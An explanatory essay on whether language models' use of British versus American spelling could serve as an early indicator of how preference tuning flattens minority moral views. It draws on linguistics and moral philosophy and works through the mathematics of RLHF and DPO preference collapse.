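# Regional spelling and dialect as a test of how language models treat minority moral views

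## Spelling variants, moral disagreement and how a model is trained

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People use these models to draft letters, explain homework and talk over what they ought to do. Most English text online follows American spelling, and the models mostly write American English unless someone asks for another kind. They also answer moral questions on which people disagree, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant tends to narrow the range of views in its answers.

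Counting how often a model writes *colour* or *color* is quick and easy. Measuring how it treats minority moral views is slow and open to dispute, because somebody has to write the questions, survey people for comparison and judge answers that are rarely clear-cut. If the spelling count helped predict the result of the slower measurement, it could serve as an early warning. Whether it does is an open question, and stating that question precisely requires some terms from linguistics, machine learning and moral philosophy.

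### Regional variants, dialects and written standards

A regional variant is one of two or more accepted forms of the same word or construction. The best-known English variants are spellings, such as *colour* and *color*, *centre* and *center*, or *defence* and *defense*. Others involve vocabulary (*lorry* and *truck*, *aubergine* and *eggplant*) or grammar (a British sports reporter can write "the team are winning", where an American would write "is"). Much of the spelling split goes back to two dictionaries, Samuel Johnson's of 1755 and Noah Webster's of 1828. Usage was looser before them, and Shakespeare's first folios have both *center* and *centre*.

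Some spelling pairs don't reliably distinguish British from American writing. Oxford University Press has long preferred *realize*, which many people take for an American spelling. For this reason, *Mapping the Americanization of English in Space and Time* (Gonçalves, Loureiro-Porto and colleagues, 2017) omits the *-ize* and *-ise* verbs from its word list, except for *analyse* and *paralyse*. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) includes them in its much longer list of 1,813 pairs. A list like that would classify a British author who follows Oxford style as partly American.

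A dialect, unlike a spelling variant, is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group. A written standard is the variety that dictionaries and grammar books codify and schools teach. Trudgill (1999) argues in *Standard English* that Standard English is itself a dialect, distinguished by its grammar, and that only 12 to 15% of people in Britain speak it natively. Many other English dialects allow *I seen it*, *hisself* or *I don't want none*. Trudgill adds that Standard English has nothing to do with spelling or punctuation.

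*Colour* and *color* belong to two written standards, each correct in its own country, while *I seen it* breaks the rules of both. A Yorkshire speaker who says "I were" still writes *colour*. A model could use British spelling in every answer and never use the grammar that most British people grew up speaking. The people who judge a model's answers may also accept a foreign spelling but mark down a dialect form as a mistake, which is a reason to treat spelling and dialect as separate evidence.

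### How developers train a model

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model trained only to predict text. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next piece a higher probability next time. If the training text uses *color* three quarters of the time and *colour* the rest, a base model with no other clue to the spelling should write *color* about three quarters of the time. It should write *color* less often if the passage already contains a British word such as *lorry*.

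A base model continues text, which makes it awkward to use; given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this point. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it prompts with good answers and train it to reproduce them. In preference tuning, they use raters' judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the two common methods of preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the language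 model directly from the pairs of answers.

Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the proportions in that text. If a quarter of writers use *colour*, a model that gives *colour* no probability predicts badly. Preference tuning does not reward matching those proportions. If one spelling scores even slightly higher, the only part of the objective that helps keep the other in use is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and developers choose how strong to make that penalty.

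### Value pluralism, disagreement and pluralistic alignment

The word "pluralism" has at least two meanings in this field. In moral philosophy, value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one. Monists hold that all other values reduce to a single one, such as well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that the thesis is about the nature of value and does not imply relativism, the view that every value system is equally true. Value pluralism also differs from political pluralism, a view about how far governments may restrict people's freedom to live by their own values.

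Value pluralism is a philosophical thesis, not a claim about how many people hold each view. Monists who all care only about well-being could still be evenly split on gambling because they disagree about its effects, while convinced value pluralists could all agree. A spread of opinion in a survey is therefore not evidence for or against value pluralism.

Pluralistic alignment is the engineering aim of designing models to serve people who hold different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

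- An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a particular perspective on request, say that of a devout Muslim or a libertarian, and does so faithfully.
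- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 30% of that population thinks gambling wrong, so do 30% of the model's answers.

Sorensen and colleagues point out a weakness in each form. A badly drawn window produces false balance. Steering requires somebody to decide which perspectives are allowed, and a perspective defined too broadly becomes a stereotype. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion, and it is hard to say which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

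Steering and matching apply to spelling fairly easily. A tester can ask a model for British English, or check whether it writes *colour* as often as a given group of writers does. The Overton form hardly applies, because nobody wants an essay that prints "colour/color" throughout. A spelling test therefore can't show whether a model lays out several moral views side by side, which is how many people would want it to handle a contested question.

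### Flattening and amplification

A minority form or view is flattened when a model expresses it less often than the reference population does. The reference population is the group of people or body of text the model is compared with, and the majority form is the more frequent one there.

Amplification is the log-odds of the majority form in the model's output minus its log-odds in the reference population. If a spelling makes up 75% of occurrences in the population and 95% in the output, its odds are 3 to 1 in the population and 19 to 1 in the output. Amplification is then ln(19) − ln(3), or about 1.85. Zero means that the model uses the majority form in the same proportion as the population, and a negative number means that it uses the form less.

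Subtracting the percentages would hide how much of its share the minority form loses. Rises from 75% to 95% and from 50% to 70% are both 20 points, but the other form loses four fifths of its share in the first case and two fifths in the second. The amplification scores differ accordingly, at 1.85 and 0.85. If a form never appears in the sample, the odds are infinite, so the measure needs a large sample or a small correction to the counts.

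The model's American share and the corpus's American share must also be measured in the same unit before one is subtracted from the other. Nayeem and Rafiei weigh the American and British evidence in each answer, then label the whole answer by whichever is greater. If the evidence in every answer were 75% American, the model would get the American label 100% of the time. Comparing that figure with a corpus in which 75% of words are American would suggest extreme amplification when there was none.

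### Default collapse and steerability loss

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two ways post-training can narrow a model, either of which can occur without the other. In default collapse, the model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one form or view. In steerability loss, the model becomes less able to adopt another form or view when asked.

A model that writes *color* whenever the user doesn't specify a spelling, but switches completely to British spelling when asked, has a collapsed default but has lost no steerability. Dierking and colleagues produced nearly the same combination with values. They trained a Llama-3.1 model towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, until it took that side on nearly every neutral question and could no longer take the other when told to. They then gave it a little extra training, only in recognising which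 answer expressed which side. Its steerability on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default mostly stayed the same.

The opposite case is a model that mixes the two spellings in the proportions of its training text and keeps mixing them when a user asks for British English only. StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, comes close. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked it encyclopedic questions, 74% of its answers were in American English by default, and 70% still were after a request for British English. The same request lowered the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 79% to 45%. StableLM's result shows low steerability, but showing a loss of steerability would require comparing the model with an earlier version. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, made that kind of comparison and found that current instruction tuning reduces both steerability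 and the match to human distributions, though the base models were poor at following instructions.

### Whose majority?

American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six collections of training text that Nayeem and Rafiei audited, with shares from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a corpus of books. But the spellings most common in training text may well be those of a minority of English speakers. British conventions took root in the schools, courts and newspapers of India and Nigeria under colonial rule. Those two countries and the United Kingdom together have roughly 460 million English speakers, compared with about 300 million in the United States, although the Indian figure depends heavily on how fluent a person must be to count.

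People don't always write the way they were taught at school, either. Gonçalves and colleagues analysed 213 million English tweets with known locations, sent between 2010 and 2016, and found that American English was dominant outside the United Kingdom. India was a notable exception, where British vocabulary prevailed as it did in the United Kingdom and Ireland. A model's spelling could therefore be compared with at least three standards, which may differ: the training text, the norm that speakers learned, and what they actually type.

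The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose American spelling makes up 75% of a model's output and 75% of its training text. Measured against that text, the model's amplification is zero. Now suppose that only 40% of the world's English writers use American spelling and the rest use British. Measured against these writers, British spelling is the majority form, at odds of 3 to 2, but the model uses it at odds of 1 to 3. Amplification is then ln(1/3) − ln(3/2), or about −1.5. The model underuses the majority form, not a minority one, because it matches the proportions in its training text.

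The same difficulty is greater with moral views. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 25 countries whether nine behaviours were morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Answers varied widely between countries, with the United States somewhere in the middle on most behaviours. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), half or more of adults in every Latin American and African country surveyed call abortion morally unacceptable, while in most of the European countries the vast majority do not. Gambling is morally unacceptable to 89% of Indonesians and 71% of Italians but to no more than about a third of Australians, so which view of gambling is the minority one depends on the country.

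A quarter of Australians find gambling acceptable and 43% do not regard it as a moral issue, so none of the three answers has a majority unless two are combined. Unlike spelling pairs, which already have two sides, moral questions require the researcher to decide what the sides are, and that decision affects the amplification score.

Spelling and moral views are also hard to measure against the same baseline. A short script can count spellings in a training corpus, but moral views are harder to count, and studies of opinion usually compare models with surveys of people. A spelling score and a moral score could therefore differ just because one is measured against text and the other against a national survey.

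### Two claims

The weaker claim behind using spelling as a test is that whatever pushes *colour* out of a model's answers also pushes out minority moral views. Evidence that the same change in training moves both in the same direction, and more strongly as the training pressure rises, would support this claim. The two effects need not be equal in size. The claim would fail if British spelling were lost mainly because of the mix of text in the training data, and moral variety mainly because raters and developers deliberately favour certain answers.

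The stronger claim is that a model's score on spelling predicts its score on moral views. Supporting it would require both scores for many models, named reference populations, and a relationship that also holds in models not used to find it. The spelling score would also have to predict moral scores better than simpler factors do, such as a model's size or who built it.

The same process could affect how models handle both spelling and moral views without making their scores on the two correlate, because developers pay close attention to what their models say about abortion and very little to how they spell *centre*. The scores could also correlate without a shared process, if large models follow every sort of instruction better than small ones do.

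The figures from Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that this second worry is reasonable. On the encyclopedic questions, their ten models, all from early 2025 or before, gave between 69% and 79% American answers by default. Scores this close together are of little use for predicting anything else. When asked for British English, the same models ranged from 42% to 70%. This wider spread is more promising, but the three least responsive models were also the three smallest. If spelling predicts anything, how far a model shifts on request looks like a better predictor than its default, provided that researchers first account for model size.

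Hardly anyone has asked directly whether a model's handling of regional spelling predicts its handling of minority moral views. Nayeem and Rafiei raise the possibility that the sources behind the default to American English also carry American perspectives, but they measure only language. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), treats the narrowing of language, perspective and reasoning as interrelated. This is plausible, but showing that one predicts the other would require a correlation between spelling scores and moral-view scores across many models.

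## Whether spelling rules and moral rules are alike enough to compare

Calling spelling and moral views "alike" can mean that they are the same kind of norm, that a language model learns them in the same way, or that its designers should treat them in the same way. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Even if spelling is trivial and morality is grave, for example, a model could learn both from the same text by the same method. Most of the philosophy and psychology on the subject is about the first claim, which matters least for a spelling test.

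### The comparison with grammar

The best-known comparison between morality and language comes from Rawls (1999), who suggests in *A Theory of Justice* that moral theory might begin by describing a skill people already have, as a linguist describes a speaker's sense of grammar. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is malformed without being able to name the rule it breaks. Describing this ability requires principles far more elaborate than those in a school grammar book. Rawls expected the sense of justice to be similar, in that people readily judge particular cases, but the principles that would reproduce their judgments may go well beyond everyday maxims.

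The legal scholar John Mikhail later developed this remark into a theory of moral judgment modelled on universal grammar, the inborn knowledge that, according to Noam Chomsky, lets children learn any human language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2020), in *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy*, ask how far the parallel goes, and whether people with different moral grammars might find each other as incomprehensible as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. In ordinary moral disagreements, though, people understand each other. An Indonesian who thinks gambling is wrong can understand an Australian who thinks it is harmless.

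Rawls's comparison of moral judgment to grammar gives only limited support to a spelling test. He was interested in tacit knowledge, whereas spelling is among the most explicit kinds of linguistic knowledge, since children learn it from teachers and adults look it up. An American who reads *colour* notices a foreign spelling but still finds the sentence well formed. Dialect grammar is much closer to what Rawls had in mind, because people who grew up saying *I seen it* have a sense of which sentences are well formed that they didn't learn at school.

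In making the comparison, Rawls also set aside the question of whether people's principles of justice differ, and considered only his own opinions and his reader's. A test of how language models treat minority moral views is about those differences.

People also revise their moral judgments by thinking about them. They rarely revise their views on grammar this way, and almost never their views on spelling, such as whether *colour* is correct. Rawls calls the end point reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches after weighing several conceptions of justice and either changing some judgments to fit one of them or keeping the original convictions.

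### Conventions and moral rules

In an influential account, the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* describes a convention as a solution to a coordination problem, a situation in which people care more about making matching choices than about which choice they make. Nearly everyone follows the convention, such as driving on the left, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if they do, but another arrangement would have worked as well.

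Lewis's account fits the spelling *colour* reasonably well. Any spelling that readers recognise will do, and British writers keep the *u* largely because other British writers keep it. If the account fully explained spelling, a worldwide switch to *color* would do little harm beyond the trouble of switching. The account fits moral views badly, because people who think abortion is wrong don't make that view depend on their neighbours' agreement, and they would not accept the opposite view as an equally good solution to the same problem.

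From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel tested whether people draw this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, Turiel and his collaborators described a misdeed to a child and asked whether it was wrong. They then asked whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country, and why. Children typically said that hitting and stealing were wrong everywhere, whatever the principal said, and gave as their reason that somebody got hurt. They judged chewing gum in class, or calling the teacher by her first name, wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children treated the two kinds of misdeed differently by age four.

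By Turiel's criteria, British spelling is a convention. Writing *color* is a mistake for a pupil in Leeds, but it would not be if the teacher allowed American spelling or if the pupil went to school in Chicago.

The distinction is less clear than the early results suggest, because nearly all the harmful acts in those studies were playground harms. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked 1,635 adults about a wider range of cases. 44% said it was OK for a teacher to spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the principal allowed it, but only 5% did when they forbade it. For the physical abuse of trainee commandos in mock interrogations, the figures were 58% and 9%. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had found the survey online, and the order of the questions affected the answers in most of the scenarios. But gaps this wide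 are hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge harm without regard to authority. The results for hair-pulling, a playground case, were closer to Turiel's prediction, with 14% accepting it when authority permitted it and 4% when it did not.

Some communities also treat rules as moral that others treat as conventions. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1987 study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave most of the "moral" answers when asked about addressing a teacher by his first name. That is a standard example of breaking a convention in the American research. People therefore disagree about which rules are moral, as well as about what morality requires.

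Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use one theory to explain both spelling rules and moral rules. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. On these definitions, a teacher who corrects *color* and a neighbour who condemns a gambler are both enforcing a norm.

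This theory is the strongest case that spelling and moral norms are alike, but it explains only how standards arise and persist. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the same process can stabilise bad behaviour. The theory could explain why a community condemns gambling without settling whether gambling is wrong. No such question remains about *colour* once someone has explained why the British spell it that way.

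### What arbitrary rules can reveal

Studying an arbitrary rule can still be a good way to learn about a serious one. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits somebody else, while nobody is materially better off when a person obeys a silly rule, such as a dress code, though onlookers may care a great deal.

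Their model shows how silly rules might be useful. Two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet a third party who may break a rule. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do, and the third party obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Members don't know how many punishers the group contains. They revise their estimate after each encounter and leave the group if they expect to be worse off staying. Punishers give up a little each time to signal that they are punishers.

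When somebody breaks a silly rule, the victim loses nothing, so group members can learn from these encounters at little risk. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, a member gets ten chances to learn for every one with something at stake. In simulations with 100 agents per group, when signalling took little effort, groups with many silly rules survived an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement better than other groups did. They also broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers to make membership worthwhile. When signalling took a lot of effort, however, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn to enforce and obey rules reliably.

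A spelling test would work on the same principle, using an easy observation about something minor in place of a difficult one about something serious. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the principle holds only because a punisher punishes every violation, silly or important. If some members enforced only the dress code and others only the ban on theft, seeing a bareheaded man rebuked would be no evidence about whether theft is punished. The model assumes this link between the two kinds of enforcement, but anyone using spelling as a test has to show that a similar link exists in language models.

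The test does not require spelling rules and moral rules to be alike. Miners used canaries to detect carbon monoxide because the gas poisons both birds and people, and affects the birds sooner. Similarly, *colour* could be a useful indicator if the training that removes it also acts on minority moral views. Lewis and Turiel give good reasons to think that spelling and morality are different kinds of thing, but those reasons count against the test only if the difference also changes how a model learns them.

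### What a model learns

A base model learns moral views the same way it learns spelling, from its training text. It learns, for example, that sermons tend to condemn gambling. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives some evidence that this process shapes a model's moral concepts. The study used probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, for six moral categories such as care and loyalty. The relations among the six reflected the statistics of the training text. They showed no sign of the grouping that a leading psychological theory predicts, although the test was too weak to rule it out.

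In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give evidence that models use the same components for moral and non-moral verdicts. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version was better by some standard, which could be moral, prudential, aesthetic, or based on etiquette or evidence. In each of 14 open models, they had already picked ten attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones, because these heads affected the model's moral verdicts. The same heads contributed about as much to verdicts by the other standards. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The models could still classify the pairs, giving the highest probability to the human annotators' answer 81 to 92%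 of the time when asked what each phrase was "a matter of".

Etiquette is about the closest thing to spelling in that study, so the result is encouraging for the test. But judging someone's conduct is different from choosing a spelling. The same heads also responded to whether a person had won or lost a raffle, which suggests that they process good and bad outcomes generally, and *colour* is neither better nor worse than *color*. Liga and colleagues also had the models choose between option A and option B. In that format, only six or seven of the 14 models were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets tried.

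*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that judgments of language and morality directly interfere with each other in some language models. The researchers described each of 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, in four sentences with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05, but in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, that model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. The same error appeared in many other open models, but not in the closed models in the study.

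Cho and colleagues checked three models before and after post-training and found the internal overlap between grammar and morality both times, so it does not come from post-training alone. They suspect that the overlap begins with the word "good", which people use for both deeds and sentences, and that post-training reinforces it by drawing together answers that earn similar rewards. If they are right, raters who mark dialect down as bad English might also affect how a model handles morality. This applies less to British spelling, which is not an error.

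Models can also copy forms whether or not anyone enforces them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer run by a small language model among AI agents that discussed exam questions only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Some of these agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The better the newcomer's system was at following the rule, the more of these habits it copied. It kept copying them under a 200-word limit, even when the habit was to begin each answer with a sonnet. Children are more selective and copy less when copying has drawbacks. However, the agents' rules were all arbitrary, and the newcomer learned them from conversation rather than from training, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about moral views.

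Developers are most likely to treat spelling and morality differently during post-training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written charter of principles. Such a charter is far more likely to cover honesty than spelling, so this training may shape a model's moral views but not its spelling. If so, a spelling score should be a better guide to how a model handles moral questions on which the developer has no policy, perhaps gambling, than to how it handles those on which the developer has a firm one.

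### What a designer should preserve

A writer who chooses *colour* wrongs nobody. But people who hold a moral view believe it is correct, and when they act on it, they affect others who may not share it. Developers therefore have a reason to narrow moral variety on purpose, and they have no such reason for spelling.

In the survey by Kelly and colleagues, 7% of those who saw the slavery questions said that slavery in the American South was OK. A model that matched those respondents exactly would defend it in 7% of its answers. A developer would be right to reduce that to zero, even though doing so would produce a very high amplification score. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which proposes that AI systems follow rules the affected parties could agree on, sets a similar limit for personal assistants: they may adapt to their user's values, but they should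 not be able to harm other people severely or permanently.

This argument justifies less narrowing than it seems to. The limit on assistants applies to what they do, and explaining an unpopular opinion seldom causes severe harm. A view also isn't wrong just because few people hold it. A developer who wants only to stop a model from defending slavery may accidentally stop it from making the case against gambling too, and a single moral-views score would mix the two effects. Rawls's account of reflection gives a reason to care about the unintended loss. In his account, people reach considered judgments by weighing rival views, and they can't weigh views they never encounter. Leibo and colleagues worry instead that aligning AI to one set of values may impose one group's values on others.

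However, the loss of a spelling such as *colour* may wrong somebody, even if its use wrongs nobody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who follow them. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending far more arrows than they use, and they follow rules about length and feathers that do not improve the arrows' flight. One man makes his too long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

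Language can also mark membership in a group. If a model "corrects" a Nigerian lawyer's spelling or a Yorkshire speaker's grammar, the writer may reasonably take it as a judgment on where they come from. This argument is strongest for dialect, which many people already treat as a sign of poor education, and weaker for spellings backed by a national standard. It shows that regional variety is worth keeping for its own sake, even if it predicts nothing about morals. But it doesn't make spelling a moral matter in the way slavery is, because restoring *colour* barely burdens anyone else.

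A remedy for spelling needs a further argument before it can be applied to moral views. A method that makes a model use *colour* as often as its training text does might also work on moral views, if the model learned both in the same way. But it would bring back the defence of slavery along with the case against gambling, so somebody would still have to decide which views to restore. Separating conventions from moral questions won't settle that, since American and Arab schoolchildren disagreed about whether calling a teacher by first name is a moral question.

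## Why training favours the majority form: the mathematics

If a base model writes *color* three quarters of the time, preference tuning can push that share close to 100%, leave it unchanged, or bring it below half. In theory, the outcome depends on the base model's share, the split among the raters, and one number the developer chooses.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the relation for a choice between two answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′, an ideally tuned model gives y with a probability proportional to y's base probability times p^(1/β), where β is the number the developer sets. For y′, the last factor is (1 − p)^(1/β). The formula applies equally to two spellings and to two moral views, so there is good reason to expect tuning to flatten both, though by very different amounts.

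### From the raters' choices to the tuned model

The derivation starts with the reward model, which turns the raters' choices into scores. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater picks y depends only on the gap between the scores r(y) and r(y′):

P(y preferred) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Developers adjust the scores until this formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. With enough data, the best fit predicts a share of exactly p, so the gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the raters' preference. The gap is zero if the raters split evenly, 0.20 if 55% prefer y, and 1.39 if 80% do.

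Developers then tune the language model to earn a high average score. If that were the only goal, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. This divergence is zero when the two models give each answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The starting model has usually had some supervised fine-tuning, but the examples below assume that it kept the base model's proportions.

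For two answers, let b be the base model's share of y and x the tuned model's share. The developer wants the x that maximises

x·r(y) + (1 − x)·r(y′) − β·[x·ln(x/b) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − b))]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero and rearranging gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β

The last step is to replace the score gap with the raters' log-odds and take exponentials:

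x/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Tuning multiplies the odds of y by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. A small β here means a weak penalty, but some papers use the opposite convention. Dierking and colleagues' values of 5 to 1,000 correspond to 0.2 down to 0.001 on this scale. Only the score gap divided by β matters, so a reward model that gives half the true gap has the same effect at β = 0.1 as an accurate one at β = 0.2.

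### Four cases

The table applies the formula at β = 0.1, the upper end of the typical range. The first three cases are about spelling, and *color* is the majority form in the training text. The fourth is a moral question on which the base model gives both sides equal probability and 80% of the raters take one side.

| Case | Majority share before tuning | Raters who prefer the majority form | Odds multiplied by | Majority share after tuning |
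|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Spelling, indifferent raters | 75% | 50% | 1 | 75% |
| (b) Spelling, slight preference for *color* | 75% | 55% | 7.4 | 96% |
| (c) Spelling, slight preference for *colour* | 75% | 45% | 1/7.4 | 29% |
| (d) Moral question, 80/20 split | 50% | 80% | about 1 million | 99.9999% |

The result in case (a) is the same at any β, because one raised to any power is one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the general result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however weak the penalty.

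In case (b), *colour* falls from 25% to 4% of uses, although 45% of the raters prefer it. At β = 0.01, it would fall just as far even if 49.5% of the raters preferred it.

Case (c) shows that tuning doesn't always favour the form that dominates the training text. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' condition for a tie, the two spellings are equally likely after tuning when the reward gap equals β times the gap between their log-probabilities in the starting model. Here, that happens when 52.7% of raters prefer *colour*.

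In case (d), which uses Slocum and colleagues' own figures, a view with 20% support survives in about one answer in a million.

Moral questions often have more than two answers, and a plurality can then be enough for one answer to dominate. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If the base model gives all four answers equally often, the tuned model recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Even a 40% plurality, with the other answers at 30%, 20% and 10%, would rise to about 95%. Extending the mathematics to more than two answers assumes that a single set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences.

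### Would tuning settle on one of two synonyms?

Slocum and colleagues also apply their result to word choice. They write that even if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the tuned model would choose one of them nearly all of the time. *Colour* and *color* are closer in meaning than almost any synonyms, so by the same reasoning the tuned model would rarely use the British spelling.

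The formula supports the remark only in part. If the raters and the base model are both evenly split, the tuned model uses each word half the time. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is strongest, the remark is an overstatement. With an evenly split base model, one word reaches 99% only if 61% of the raters prefer it, which is hardly indifference. If the base model already uses the word 75% of the time, 59% is enough. The remark is about right at β = 0.01, where the penalty is weakest, because 51.1% is then enough even with an evenly split base model.

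Slocum and colleagues cite as evidence academic writing, where words typical of ChatGPT became far more frequent after its release. But a strong preference for those words among raters would have produced the same rise, so the rise does not show that near-indifference among raters is enough to cause it.

### What the raters' share averages over

The share p is an average over everyone who rated the answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model blends the preferences of different groups in proportion to how much of the feedback each supplies. In principle, a small group can therefore strongly influence anything the others ignore. If four fifths of the raters don't notice spelling and choose at random, while the rest pick the American version 95% of the time, then p is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.59. At β = 0.1, the tuned model then writes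 *color* 99% of the time, up from 75% before tuning.

Chakraborty and colleagues' own experiment gives reason not to rely on this arithmetic. They combined two groups' feedback on film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared about tone. By the formula, the minority should have decided the length, but the tuned model wrote very positive reviews without keeping them short. Perhaps the most positive reviews tended to be long. Raters choose between whole answers, so a feature that matters to few of them can be outweighed by one that matters to most.

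The formula also treats a mistaken rater like a dissenting one. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used set of comparisons, and that much of this disagreement was probably random noise. When the minority has made a mistake, such as approving a wrong sum, exaggerating the majority is useful because it works like a majority vote. But the formula also exaggerates an 80/20 split about gambling, where the minority may not be mistaken.

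### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a penalty, a 51/49 split among raters is enough to cause it, because the majority's answer scores slightly higher and always giving that answer maximises the model's score.

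The penalty prevents this but introduces another distortion. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so the tuned model matches the raters only if the base model was evenly divided. If the base model writes *color* 75% of the time and 60% of the raters prefer *colour*, the tuned odds of *color* are 3 × (0.4/0.6), or 2 to 1. The tuned model then writes *color* 67% of the time, rather than the 40% that would match the raters. If the base model never gives a particular answer, the tuned model won't either, however strongly the raters prefer it.

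Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove this inherited bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the training target is itself biased. They therefore propose a different objective, as do Slocum and colleagues.

They call the starting model's influence a bias because they want the tuned model to match its raters. Someone who wants the tuned model to match its training text would not call that influence a bias. In case (a), amplification is zero when measured against the text but 1.10 when measured against the evenly divided raters.

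Xiao and colleagues also looked for collapse in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and compared their probabilities. In many pairs, the starting model gave nearly all of the combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preference was much less lopsided. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer, and two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. The finding is therefore weak evidence about views. Comparing two answers that differ only in *color* and *colour* would avoid the problem.

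### When training misses the optimum

The formula describes the best possible result of tuning, which real training may not reach. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the full reward if the format was correct, so the model should have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the standard runs. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the starting model had already favoured.

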